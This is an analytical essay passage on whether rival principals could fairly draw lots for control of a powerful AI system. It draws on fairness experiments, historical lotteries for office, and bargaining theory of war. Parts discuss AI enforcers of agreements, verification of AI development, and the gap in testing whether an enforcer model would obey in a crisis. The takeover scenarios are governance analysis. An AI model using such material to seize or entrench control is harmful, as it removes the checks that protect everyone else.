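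The experimenters then told participants whether the winning ticket was one of theirs. If it was, participants could reallocate their ten tickets before learning which one had won. In one version, they revised 68% of these choices, usually by giving each family five tickets. Across four versions, the most common pattern (44% of cases) was to equalise the overall chances first, then switch to five tickets each. Participants equalised the overall chances and kept that allocation in only 17% of cases.

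Each step looks fair, but together they favour family A. If the computer gives ten tickets to A and the participant gives her ten to B, each family has a 50% chance. But if she splits her tickets equally between the families whenever one of hers wins, A has a 75% chance, because it gets another try if it loses the first time, like the second toss that Machina's mother refused her son.

Participants may have known what was fair and then given in to sympathy. If so, those who noticed that they kept doing this should have wanted to prevent it. Andreoni and colleagues let 72 people revise several choices, then offered them the chance to give up that right in later rounds. Participants gave it up 41% of the time, insisted on keeping it 30% of the time and had no preference otherwise. But those who had always switched to an equal split were the least willing to give up the right. They did so only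 17% of the time and chose to keep it more than half the time.

Another 46 participants wrote instructions in advance for what to do if the winning ticket was one of theirs, and 57% of those instructions asked for an equal split, so they were not acting on a sudden change of heart. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most people follow a simple rule of giving equal chances to the people they are dealing with, and apply it afresh at each stage. Some participants wrote only "Same as before" when asked why they had revised their choices.

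The participants had nothing to gain from the result, so they resemble onlookers more than losing principals. Onlookers still matter in a draw over control, because a loser who wants a second draw may need support from officials, engineers or the public. These experiments suggest that many onlookers would see the request as reasonable. Andreoni and colleagues cite one earlier study in which players had their own money at stake and revised their choices less often, but those players also had selfish reasons for their choices.

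If a draw is held in one step, with no partial results, people have no halfway point at which to reopen it. Letting people give up the right to revise their choices also helps. When participants had that option, they changed 37% of their choices instead of 65%, although those who most wanted to revise kept the right to do so.

### Giving a chance and giving a share

People who hold power may also have to decide whether to offer others a chance of control or a share of resources. If only one person can win, someone who cares only about final results and would rather have the prize herself has no reason to offer a rival a chance.

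*Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale* (Le Lec, 2019) reprints a 2010 paper by Michał Krawczyk and Fabrice Le Lec that tested this prediction in an experiment. The 128 participants, mostly students in Amsterdam, worked in changing pairs. One member of each pair had ten tokens and could give any number to the other, who had no say. About half of the deciders kept all ten tokens every time. The table covers the 35 who gave something in at least one of the games without chance, and shows their average gift when both players' prizes were €20.

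| What each token provided | Average number given away |
|---|---|
| €2 for certain | 2.43 |
| A 10% chance of €20, with a separate draw for each player | 1.98 |
| A 10% chance of €20, with only one possible winner | 1.34 |

The last figure is well above zero, so some people value sharing chances even when the result is bound to be unequal. But participants gave away only a little over half as many tokens as they did when sharing money. Krawczyk and Le Lec conclude that people care about both the chances and the results. A lottery over control is like the last row, since only one principal can win. If the pattern carries over, a strong principal would give its rivals less when dividing chances of control than when dividing guaranteed shares.

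*Dictating the Risk* (Brock, Lange and Ozbay, 2012; journal version 2013) reached a similar conclusion from a related experiment. People who gave more money when there was no risk were also more likely to equalise chances when there was. Gifts were generally smaller if the recipient had to bear a risk.

Krawczyk and Le Lec argued in 2016 that these results were weaker evidence than they seemed. In the versions that were easiest to compare, where each token was worth either ten cents or a 1% chance of $10 to both players, the amounts given did not differ significantly. Recipients who were paid by lottery also couldn't tell how much the other player had given them, which made it easier for that player to hide being selfish. In the Amsterdam experiment, recipients learned what the other player had decided.

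Even people who share chances may dislike the inequality that a draw produces. According to Andreoni and colleagues, *Just Luck*, a 2013 study by Cappelen and others, found that people are especially unwilling to accept differences that come from luck instead of choice. When P, Q and R all choose to enter the same draw, only luck separates the winner from the losers.

### From ten dollars to control

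None of these experiments directly tests a draw for control of a government or a powerful AI system. Most of the prizes were worth $40 or less, and the life-and-death decisions were hypothetical. Many participants were students, although the American and Swiss samples show that a dislike of lotteries extends beyond universities. The small stakes are therefore a more serious limitation than the samples, and it isn't clear which way the small stakes bias the results.

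Higher stakes made Keren and Teigen's students less willing to choose a coin toss, but they might make people more willing to accept a bad result. In an internet experiment on bargaining, Roider and Schmitz (2008) imitated high stakes by giving some participants lottery tickets for several large prizes instead of cash. Those participants rejected unfair offers less often than participants given ordinary cash, and a 24-hour cooling-off period reduced their rejections further. The cash group's rejection rate stayed higher after the wait.

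People who reject an unfair offer give up whatever it contained, so they lose more by protesting when the stakes are larger. A loser under random dictatorship may have nothing to give up, since the winner's favourite policy can be worth 0 to the loser. A guaranteed minimum payoff would give the loser something to lose. A better prospect for the loser didn't persuade the students Keren and Teigen studied to choose the coin, but it could still give a losing principal a reason to comply.

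Laboratory experiments also lack much of what would make compliance difficult. When Oechssler's participants rejected a result, they used an option the rules gave them, and the experimenters paid everyone as promised. Winners could not rewrite the rules or take what the loser already owned, and losers had no way to organise resistance.

A closer test would have groups draw lots for control of a shared fund over many rounds. The winner could change the rules, and the losers could pay for a chance to remove the winner. Researchers could then see whether losers complied more often when they had negotiated the odds themselves, when they kept a guaranteed minimum, or when the group drew lots only after failing to reach a compromise.

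## What happened when offices, goods and military service were allotted by lottery?

Governments have allotted public office, farmland, medical insurance and the duty to fight in a war by lottery, which no laboratory experiment could do. How closely these draws resemble a lottery over control depends on what the winner could do and what the losers kept.

### Routine offices in Athens

In the fourth century BC, Athens filled nearly all its routine offices by lot, according to Aristotle's account of the city's constitution. Each of the ten tribes drew 50 men for the Council of Five Hundred, which prepared business for the Assembly of all citizens. The city also chose treasurers, auditors, market inspectors and the officials in charge of the prisons by lot. Only men whose parents were both of citizen birth qualified, which excluded women, slaves and most foreign residents.

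Winning a place brought little power. The Assembly made the decisions, and juries made the final decision on punishments. A man could serve on the Council only twice and hold any other civilian office only once. The Council's president, who kept the state seal and the keys to the treasuries, served for one night and day. Before taking office, each man answered questions about his family, taxes and military service, and anyone could object to him. After his term, auditors checked his accounts, and a jury could make an embezzler repay ten times what he had taken. A man who did not win a place kept his vote in the Assembly and could try again the next year.

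Screening was stricter in an earlier period. According to a note in Perseus, an online collection of ancient texts, each tribe first selected candidates for the nine archons, the senior magistrates, and then drew lots among those candidates.

The Athenians elected their generals instead of choosing them by lot. They could re-elect them any number of times, and voted ten times a year on whether to keep them. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a hostile work wrongly attributed to Xenophon, says that ordinary people did not want a share by lot in posts on which everyone's safety depended, and saw more to gain from leaving those posts to the most influential men.

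The Athenians also had to protect the draw from corruption. Local districts had been selling the posts allotted to them, so the city moved most of those draws to the larger tribes. On court days, each would-be juror put a ticket with his name into a chest. An official drew one ticket from each chest, and the man named on it hung up the rest in rows. He was chosen by lot because a man who did this every day would have had a chance to cheat. The official then drew black and white dice to decide which men would serve, with one white die for every five jurors needed.

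### Names in a purse in Florence

Florence began filling its highest offices by lot in 1328. According to Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview*, candidates had to belong to a guild, and a special commission voted on each name. Officials put the approved names in purses and locked the purses in the sacristy of the church of Santa Croce. When a term ended, they drew names in front of the city's leaders. They passed over anyone who had held office too recently, had a close relative in office or owed taxes.

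After the reforms of the 1340s, the chief executive body had nine members who served for two months. It had two advisory councils, one with 12 members who served for three months and one with 16 who served for four. The three bodies together had 150 places to fill each year, in a city of around 50,000 people after the Black Death. If an approved man's name was not drawn, it stayed in the purse, and later rounds of vetting did not cancel his right to a place.

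The vetting allowed a small group to control the results without cheating in the draw. From about 1387, half of the executive seats reserved for the major guilds went to men whose names were drawn from a separate small purse of people the ruling group trusted. The Medici, who dominated the city from 1434, had officials preselect candidates and rarely needed to hold office themselves. A ruling group could also gain by delaying the next round of vetting.

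Some of the strongest resistance came from groups with few or no names in the purses. In 1378, members of the minor guilds and workers without a guild rose against the dominance of the major guilds. The workers without a guild had their own purse for one draw, but the revolt failed. Florence suspended the lottery in 1495, after expelling the Medici. The family's supporters restored it in 1512 and controlled the results, then abolished the offices in 1532, when Florence became a duchy.

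### Drawing the electors in Venice

Venice chose its doge, the head of state, through a mix of lottery and election from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797. Lots helped decide only who the electors were. A first draw picked 30 members of the Great Council, an assembly of noblemen, and a second cut them to nine. The nine elected 40 men, who were cut by lot to 12. The 12 elected 25, who were cut by lot to nine. Those nine elected 45, who were cut by lot to 11. The 11 elected 41 men, who elected the doge with at least 25 votes. No family could have more than one member on any committee.

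Molinari (2019), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, suggests that the procedure was meant to stop any family from installing its own candidate and gaining permanent control. Nobody could know in advance which electors to bribe. In the four votes before the last one, each person elected also needed the approval of at least three quarters of the committee, so a faction with a narrow majority often had to negotiate.

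Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, modelled a council divided into two factions that vote as blocs. Their formulas give these results for the smaller faction when the council is large:

| Share of the council | Chance of choosing the doge | Chance of forcing a negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 20% | 7% | 26% |
| 30% | 19% | 53% |
| 40% | 33% | 74% |

Under random dictatorship, the smaller faction's chance of choosing the doge would equal its share of the council. The Venetian system gave it a smaller chance, but often gave it a veto partway through the process. It could trade that veto for concessions even if the larger faction's candidate won.

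The system also rewarded broad support. Mowbray and Gollmann suppose that a new doge divides a fixed reward among his supporters. With 480 voters, each supporter would expect the most in a faction of about three quarters of the council. Under random dictatorship, members would expect more from smaller factions, so they might turn recruits away.

Doges served for life, but strict laws limited their power, and they had to pay state expenses out of their own pockets. A history on Fordham University's website describes the doge as having "much magnificence, but little real power". The 75 doges elected under this system served just under seven years on average, compared with more than 11 for their predecessors. One historian attributes the shorter terms to voters preferring older candidates to reduce the risk of a life term.

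Combining votes and lots didn't always bring peace. Genoa tried it in 1528, dividing its ruling class into 28 groups that were supposed to have equal representation. In *Much ado about nothing*, Molinari simulated the procedure and found it too biased to have reconciled the nobility.

### A short list and a blindfolded boy

The Coptic Orthodox Church, Egypt's largest Christian church, combines a negotiated list with a lottery to choose its pope. After Pope Shenouda III died in March 2012, a committee of nine clerics and nine lay leaders reduced a field of 17 candidates to five. Then 2,256 leading Copts voted to reduce the five to three, according to Egypt Independent's *Coptic Christians have a new shepherd*. Ordinary church members had no vote.

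Watani, a Coptic newspaper, reports 1,980 votes for Bishop Raphael, 1,623 for Bishop Tawadros and 1,530 for Father Raphael Ava Mina. The total is more than twice the number of voters, so many people must have supported several candidates. Even the least popular of the three had votes from about two thirds of the electorate. On 4 November, a blindfolded altar boy drew one of the three names from a bowl, and Tawadros, the runner-up, became pope.

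Each finalist had a one-in-three chance, regardless of how many votes he had received. A draw weighted by votes would have given Bishop Raphael a 39% chance. But the earlier stages made equal chances less risky, because they removed anyone most voters opposed.

The losing candidates went back to their parishes and monasteries. Egypt Independent reported applause in the cathedral, but also some disgruntled young scouts who had wanted Bishop Raphael. Watani attributed the calm to the church's treatment of the draw as God's choice, which leads people to accept the outcome of the contest. Copts also believed that the process kept out worldly influence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Egypt's new Coptic pope faces charged political scene*. A secular draw can also protect against influence, but without giving disappointed believers a religious reason to accept the result.

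### Land in Georgia, health insurance in Oregon

Between 1805 and 1833, the US state of Georgia gave away about three quarters of its land in eight lotteries. In the 1790s, land companies had bribed legislators to sell them huge tracts cheaply, and a public draw was harder to corrupt. Widows, orphans and white men who had lived in the state long enough could enter, and married men usually got two chances. In one 1832 lottery, about 85,000 people competed for some 18,300 plots of 160 acres.

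Entrants who lost in Georgia's land lotteries kept everything they already owned. Georgia took the land from the Creek and Cherokee nations, whose people lost their homes and were never in the draw. It distributed Cherokee land while the Cherokee were still living there, and the US Army forced most of those who remained to leave in 1838. The lottery may have been fair to the settlers, but Georgia had no right to give the land away.

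In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for the right to apply to a Medicaid programme, which offers public health insurance to people on low incomes. The state had money to add about 10,000 adults, and about 90,000 people joined the waiting list. Applicants had to be uninsured adults under 65 with incomes below the poverty line. The state selected about 35,000 people in eight draws between March and September. About 30% of them ended up with coverage, because many never returned the forms and others did not qualify.

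Losers kept whatever care they could already get but missed out on valuable coverage. Researchers who compared winners and losers over the next two years found that coverage reduced depression and almost eliminated catastrophic medical bills. They found no significant improvement in blood pressure or cholesterol. Winners gained no authority over losers, so accepting the result did not require anyone to obey a rival.

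### Birthdays in a jar

On 1 December 1969, during the Vietnam War, US officials drew 366 capsules from a glass jar. Each contained a date, and the order of the draw set the order in which men born from 1944 to 1950 would be called up. Men born on 14 September came first. The government eventually called men born on the first 195 dates drawn.

The officials had not mixed the capsules well. They had loaded them into a box month by month, so the capsules for the later months got less mixing and apparently stayed easier to reach.

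| Birth month | Average place in the draw | Dates called |
|---|---|---|
| January | 201 | 14 of 31 |
| December | 122 | 26 of 31 |
| Expected in a fair draw | 183.5 | about 16.5 of 31 |

The government let the results stand. For the next lottery, in July 1970, statisticians used tables of random numbers to arrange both the birth dates and the draft numbers. Officials then drew dates from one drum and numbers from another, which removed the pattern.

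A man with a low lottery number could still seek a student deferment, a medical exemption or recognition as a conscientious objector. Those routes made the burden less equal than it would have been under the draw alone. Protests against the draft continued until it ended in 1973, but opposition to the war makes it hard to tell what people thought of the lottery. Obedience does not show that men accepted the lottery either, since those who refused to serve could go to prison.

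### Conscription in 2026

Denmark still has a draft lottery but rarely depends on it. All healthy 18-year-olds are liable for service, but for many years almost all conscripts have been volunteers, and the draw only fills the remaining places, according to Defense News' *Denmark begins extended military conscription in response to Russia, Trump* (2026). The draw now treats men and women alike, according to Týden's *V Dánsku nastoupilo prvních 1600 branců do nově prodloužené vojenské služby* (2026). In August 2026, about 1,600 recruits began the first 11-month term, up from four months. Denmark also plans to raise the number of conscripts from 5,000 a year to 7,500 by 2033. If the longer term discourages volunteers, the lottery will have to fill more places.

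Germany has allowed for a draw but has not held one. Under a law that parliament passed in December 2025, service remains voluntary, but parliament can later vote to require it if too few people volunteer. A random draw would then be a last resort if more men were eligible than the army needed. ntv's *Bundeswehr beginnt mit Pflicht-Musterungen* (2026) reports that compulsory medical screening will start nationwide in July 2027, and that hundreds of young men had already received summonses by the summer of 2026. In both countries, the lottery comes after an attempt to fill the places with volunteers, which fits the experimental finding that people accept a coin toss more readily after a deadlock.

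### What the lasting systems shared

Four features could explain why some lotteries for office lasted: screened candidates, short terms, limited powers and repeated draws.

| Position filled by lot | Screening | Term | Main limit on power | Next draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athenian councillor | Questions about conduct | One year | Assembly and juries | The next year |
| Florentine executive | Vote by a commission | Two months | Consultation with two councils | Two months later |
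| Venetian elector | Noble status, and votes between draws | Usually days | A single task | When the doge died or resigned |
| Coptic pope | Committee and election | Life | Authority only within the church | After the pope's death |

Screening and limited powers appear in every row, but short terms and frequent draws do not. A Coptic pope serves for life, and Shenouda III led the church for four decades, so supporters of a losing candidate may never see another draw. They can accept that more easily when most of the electorate has already approved all the finalists, and when church members share a faith that the draw does not put at risk.

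Florence had all four features, and the Medici still took control through the screening, so the method of choosing the list of candidates matters as much as the draw. The Coptic church chose its list with a committee and then a much larger electorate. Venice placed draws between its votes, so no faction could be sure of controlling the next committee. Venice's system also lasted about three times as long as Florence's had when it was suspended in 1495, although Venice's wealth, location and closed nobility may have helped too.

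None of these lotteries put total control at stake. Athens elected its generals, Venice elected its doge, and a Florentine who won a seat had to give it up after two months. The Coptic pope's position is permanent, but he does not control the Egyptian state. Georgia's winners got permanent property but no right to govern their neighbours. The American draft could lead to a man's death, an irreversible loss, but the men with high numbers did not become his rulers.

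In each case, an authority stronger than any winner could also enforce the lottery's terms. An Athenian jury could punish a corrupt official, and the American government could enforce both the draft and the exemptions from it. If P, Q and R drew lots for permanent control of everything, the winner would control that authority too.

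## Would the losers honour the draw if they held powerful AI?

An Athenian who lost a draw for office faced juries and an Assembly stronger than he was. If nobody stands above P, Q and R, each will honour the result only if doing so is worth at least as much to it as fighting. Suppose a fight gives a loser a chance *p* of winning a prize worth *V*, at a cost of *c*, and honouring the draw gives it *r*. It complies when

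*r* ≥ *pV* − *c*.

If Q has a 30% chance of winning full control by fighting, full control is worth 1 to it, and fighting reduces its payoff by 0.1, then its expected payoff from fighting is 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.2. Q will therefore break the agreement if losing the draw leaves it with 0, but it will keep a compromise worth 0.6. The table is based on the assumptions that each principal's chance of winning a fight equals its weight and that fighting reduces each principal's payoff by 0.1.

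| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of a fight | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Value of losing the draw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of compromise C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chance of victory that would make it worth breaking C | over 80% | over 70% | over 70% |

Whoever wins the draw, both losers would rather fight, but that could change quickly. If P wins and takes charge of the AI system, Q's chance of overthrowing P might fall from 30% to 5%, and a fight would then be worth −0.05 to Q. The most dangerous time is therefore between the draw and the handover.

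If R had a 60% chance of winning a fight but a weight of only 20% in the draw, it would expect 0.5 from fighting and 0.2 from the draw, so it would have no reason to enter.

### War as a costly lottery

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats war as a costly lottery. Suppose two people can either agree on how to divide $100 or pay $20 each for a fight that gives each an even chance of winning it all. The fight is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if state A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the two states *c*ᴀ and *c*ʙ, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between *p* − *c*ᴀ and *p* + *c*ʙ. This assumes that neither state likes risk for its own sake.

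Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that each side has private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it. Both sides may then demand too much to reach a deal, as the overconfident ecologists and welfarists did. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing plans its chances depended on. Secret AI capabilities could cause the same problem after a draw, because a loser would use its own estimate of *p* to decide whether to fight.

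The other reason is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides prefer an agreement to war but at least one would have a reason to break it.

Fearon is less convinced that states fight because they can't divide what they want, since they could pay each other, link the dispute to other issues, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently avoided destructive wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But in the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, it probably occurred to nobody that the rival princes could take turns ruling, which would have violated too many conventions to work.

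Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that indivisibility can't explain war. Suppose two states, A and B, want a territory that they can't divide. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the fighting would destroy a fraction *d* of the territory's value, so A expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). A peaceful draw with the same odds is worth *p* to A and 1 − *p* to B, which is better for both. The obstacle is that the states can't commit to honouring the draw. Powell compares this to arbitration, which is cheaper than going to court but of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling.

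In Powell's basic model, war settles the dispute because it eliminates the losing state, whereas a draw leaves the loser's army intact. The model also makes losers harder to satisfy than the condition above implies, because war damages only the prize, and a party with no share of the prize loses nothing by fighting and failing. Even a 5% chance of winning a territory that has lost 90% of its value is better than nothing. The loser can be persuaded to accept nothing only if war would harm it in other ways, such as through deaths or damage to what it already owns.

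### When the prize is also a weapon

Some prizes make their owner stronger. In 1939, Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. Fearon argues that such fears can lead to a war that both sides want to avoid. Control of a very powerful AI system would be an extreme case, since the winner could use it to take everything else.

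Powell derives a test for when a coming shift in power leads to war. Suppose one side's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present. The other side will attack now if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war would destroy 10% of the prize, a shift of just over 11 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to prompt an attack. If an AI breakthrough were about to raise a rival's chance from 50% to 90%, war would have to destroy about 29% of the prize to deter an attack. The rising side would be willing to promise to stay moderate, but both sides know that it could demand more once it was stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

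An advantage in striking first can also make agreements unstable. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings doesn't restrain them, because a dead victim can't retaliate. Between states, no division is safe if A's chance of winning when it attacks first exceeds its chance when B attacks first by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. With costs of 0.1 each, a gap of more than 20 percentage points rules out a safe division.

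Fearon doubts that this has often caused wars by itself and thinks it more plausibly makes other causes worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the theory to AI and argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

### Rivals who alternate in power

Rivals can sometimes keep a bargain without outside enforcement if power changes hands. Dixit, Grossman and Gul (1998), in *A Theory of Political Compromise*, study two parties that must divide a fixed pie in every period. The party in power decides the division, and the parties' strength changes at random over time. The ruling party may share because it expects to lose power one day and wants its rival to share then.

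A simplified example shows when that motive is strong enough. Suppose each party's utility is the square root of its share, so an equal split is worth 0.71 to each in every period. If the ruling party takes everything, it gets a utility of 1 now, but from then on whichever party is in power takes everything.

| Ruling party's chance of keeping power each period | How much the next period must count, compared with this one, for sharing to last |
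|---|---|
| 10% | 44% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 99% | 99% |
| 100% | No discount is small enough |

If the parties had linear utility, they would not keep an equal split in this example, no matter how patient they were, because they would not mind the risk that sharing reduces.

*Power Fluctuations and Political Economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2009) proves a similar result for an economy in which groups also choose how much to work. Compromise is easier to sustain when power changes hands often. This contradicts the common view that a secure ruler governs better because it plans further ahead. A secure ruler also gains more from taking everything, since its victims are unlikely to gain power later. The winner of a single draw for permanent control corresponds to the last row of the table.

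Constitutional safeguards don't always help. *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), the journal version of the paper by Dixit and colleagues, finds that requiring a supermajority can reduce compromise. Opportunities to bind a successor can also do harm. According to *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise*, strong competition between parties encourages restraint in spending, but can have the opposite effect if the government can borrow. A ruler with powerful AI would have many ways besides borrowing to change what its successor inherited.

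### Giving losers a reason to comply

A guaranteed floor can satisfy the compliance condition. Suppose P, Q and R want a divisible supply of computing power and have linear values. They need floors of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which are their values of fighting in the first table. That leaves 0.3 to draw for, which equals the total they would lose by fighting. So the less they would lose by fighting, the less they can safely stake on the draw.

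The floors also need protection from the winner. If P won the remaining 0.3, it would have 0.7. If that gave it a 95% chance of beating the other two, it could expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 from seizing their shares, which is more than the 0.7 it would already have. Q and R would therefore need to keep enough strength to defend themselves, but that strength would also make it easier for them to reject the result.

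Small draws can also keep losers from fighting, but only if there are enough of them. Suppose the principals hold ten draws for a tenth of the computing power each, and their chances in a fight stay the same throughout. Q has a 24% chance of losing the first four. It could then expect only 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 from the rest, less than the 0.2 it expects from a fight. With 1,000 draws, Q's expected total would almost never fall below 0.2.

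Each draw must also shift power only slightly. Fearon notes that bargaining over strategic territory leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer causes a jump in one side's chance of victory. A single draw for the best AI model could cause such a jump, even if it were one of 1,000 draws.

The principals could instead hand their weapons, computers and AI models to a custodian before the draw. If this cut Q's chance of overturning the result from 30% to below 10%, Q would accept even a result of 0. The principals need to do this while everyone still hopes to win, because a loser that expects to end with nothing has a reason to resist the first request to disarm.

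Fearon gives a precedent for surrendering power in one's own interest. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack. But disarming is risky, because a principal that kept a hidden reserve, or was the last to hand over its weapons, might defeat the others. The principals could reduce this risk by disarming in small, matched steps, but they would still have to trust the custodian.

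### Could an AI enforce the result?

The custodian might itself be an AI. Forethought discusses several possibilities in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, mainly for a deal between the United States and China to share future resources:

- The two countries could build an impartial military force, controlled by AI systems bound to enforce the agreement.
- Each could let AI systems retaliate against violations even when retaliation no longer served its interests. This resembles the "Dead Hand", a mechanism for automatic nuclear retaliation, but the response could match the size of the violation.
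- Each could install systems that would damage its own side if it broke the deal.
- They could merge overlapping functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and currency, until neither could easily act alone.

An international police force strong enough to restrain great powers has never been feasible, partly because it would be the most valuable thing anyone could capture. Forethought suggests that an AI enforcer could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, because both sides would design it. Forethought is more hopeful than not about enforcement, but fairly unsure.

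Besides being intelligent, an AI enforcer would have to be stronger than any party and follow the agreed terms, and every party would have to be able to confirm both. If each side ran its own retaliation system instead, each would still have to inspect the other, checking software rather than weapons. Tomasik also questions whether an AI that kept learning for billions of years would keep the same goals.

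The technology for enforcing a deal is least tested early on, when a deal would bring the largest gains. One side might also pull ahead while the two were still building the enforcement system. Superintelligence could plausibly make a contract binding for parties that had already cooperated long enough to build and check that system. Until then, they would have to rely on their existing strength and interests.

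For that period, Forethought suggests a policy of balanced growth. Both sides would expand at the same rate and retaliate against small violations, so that neither became strong enough to win outright. This requires each side to observe the other's capabilities and to value future cooperation. It fails if one side can secretly develop a technology that gives it a decisive lead.

### What inspectors could check

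Two technical reports from 2025 examine how states could detect such violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* covers finding the computers used for AI, checking that known computers aren't carrying out a large training run, and confirming that the results of tests on AI models are authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification and examines how to combine them so that they cover each other's weak points. It includes ways to detect hidden backdoors in large numbers of chips, account for computing work that machines repeat, and protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

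These methods could help with disarmament before a draw, because a loser could use a hidden data centre to fight back. They would be less useful for checking an AI enforcer, because counting chips can't show whether a model would obey the agreement in a crisis. Even if nobody had faked the test results, the tests might still miss the behaviour that mattered.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges a similar gap. Ideally, it says, states might approve an AI system on the basis of a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe. The report focuses instead on limits on the computing power used in training, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to define a safety-case rule clearly. An enforcer with authority over every great power would need approval based on a safety case, which is more difficult.

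### A random number that nobody can rig

The parties also need a way to produce the result without trusting one another. In 1981, the computer scientist Manuel Blum showed how two people could toss a coin by telephone, using the example of a divorced couple deciding who gets the car. The method relies on a cryptographic *commitment*, which hides a number until the sender reveals it and prevents the sender from changing it in the meantime.

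P, Q and R could use commitments as follows:

1. Each secretly chooses a number from 0 to 99 and sends the others a commitment to it.
2. Once everyone has all the commitments, each principal opens its own.
3. They add the three numbers and keep the last two digits of the total. P wins on 0 to 49, Q on 50 to 79 and R on 80 to 99.

If the numbers are 37, 85 and 64, the total is 186, so the result is 86 and R wins. The result is random as long as at least one principal chooses its number at random and the cryptography is secure. R therefore doesn't need to trust P or Q to choose fairly.

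But whoever opens last can work out the result before the others and refuse to reveal a losing number. If the group then started again, P could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 75% by refusing once. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no exchange of messages can fully solve this problem if half or more of the parties may cheat and the others must still produce a result when someone quits. With *r* rounds of messages, a cheat can always shift the odds by an amount at least proportional to 1/*r*.

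Two parties to a draw can remove the incentive to refuse to open by agreeing that anyone who refuses loses. With three parties, this rule leaves a loophole. Suppose R opens last and refuses whenever it sees that P has won, and P and Q then hold a new draw with odds of 5 to 3 in P's favour. Q's overall chance rises from 30% to about 49%, so Q might pay R to refuse.

The principals could avoid this problem by using a public randomness service. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run one that publishes a new random number every minute, and a network of independent organisations runs another, called drand. The principals could open their commitments first, then add a number the service publishes an hour later. Nobody would know the winner when opening a commitment, so nobody would gain by refusing to open one. A corrupt service could still choose its number to favour one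 side, which is why drand needs many of its members to cooperate in producing each number.

Although a provably random result doesn't change what the loser gets or its chance of winning a fight, it removes the excuse that someone rigged the draw, which made a difference in the bargaining experiments.

### Compromises need enforcement too

An AI enforcer that could make P, Q and R honour a draw could also make them keep C, which all three prefer. Without an enforcer, C still gives them less reason to fight. P would break C only if its chance of victory rose above 80%, whereas after losing the draw it would fight if that chance were above 10%.

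However, the temptation to break C never ends, because each principal keeps some power and any of them might pull ahead. If there were a 1% chance each year that one of them gained a decisive lead and used it, C would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. Under a draw, the winner has no reason to break the agreement unless it owes the others a floor, and the losers may be too weak to resist once the handover is complete. A draw therefore carries a higher risk of a fight at the start, but that risk may fall sharply afterwards.

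A compromise with a time limit would commit the parties to less. Forethought suggests agreeing only on the resources that will be useful in the next 20 years or so, then negotiating again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 similarly provided for a review after 30 years. But whichever party was stronger at renewal would get better terms, so both might race for advantage as the date approached.

If the principals expect losers to fight, a weighted draw also stops working as the fallback in their negotiations. P, Q and R would instead compare a proposed compromise with the 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 they could expect from a fight. C is still better for all of them, but the others could now push R into accepting a deal worth only 0.11. If R became too weak to have any chance of winning a fight, its 20% weight would give it no bargaining power.
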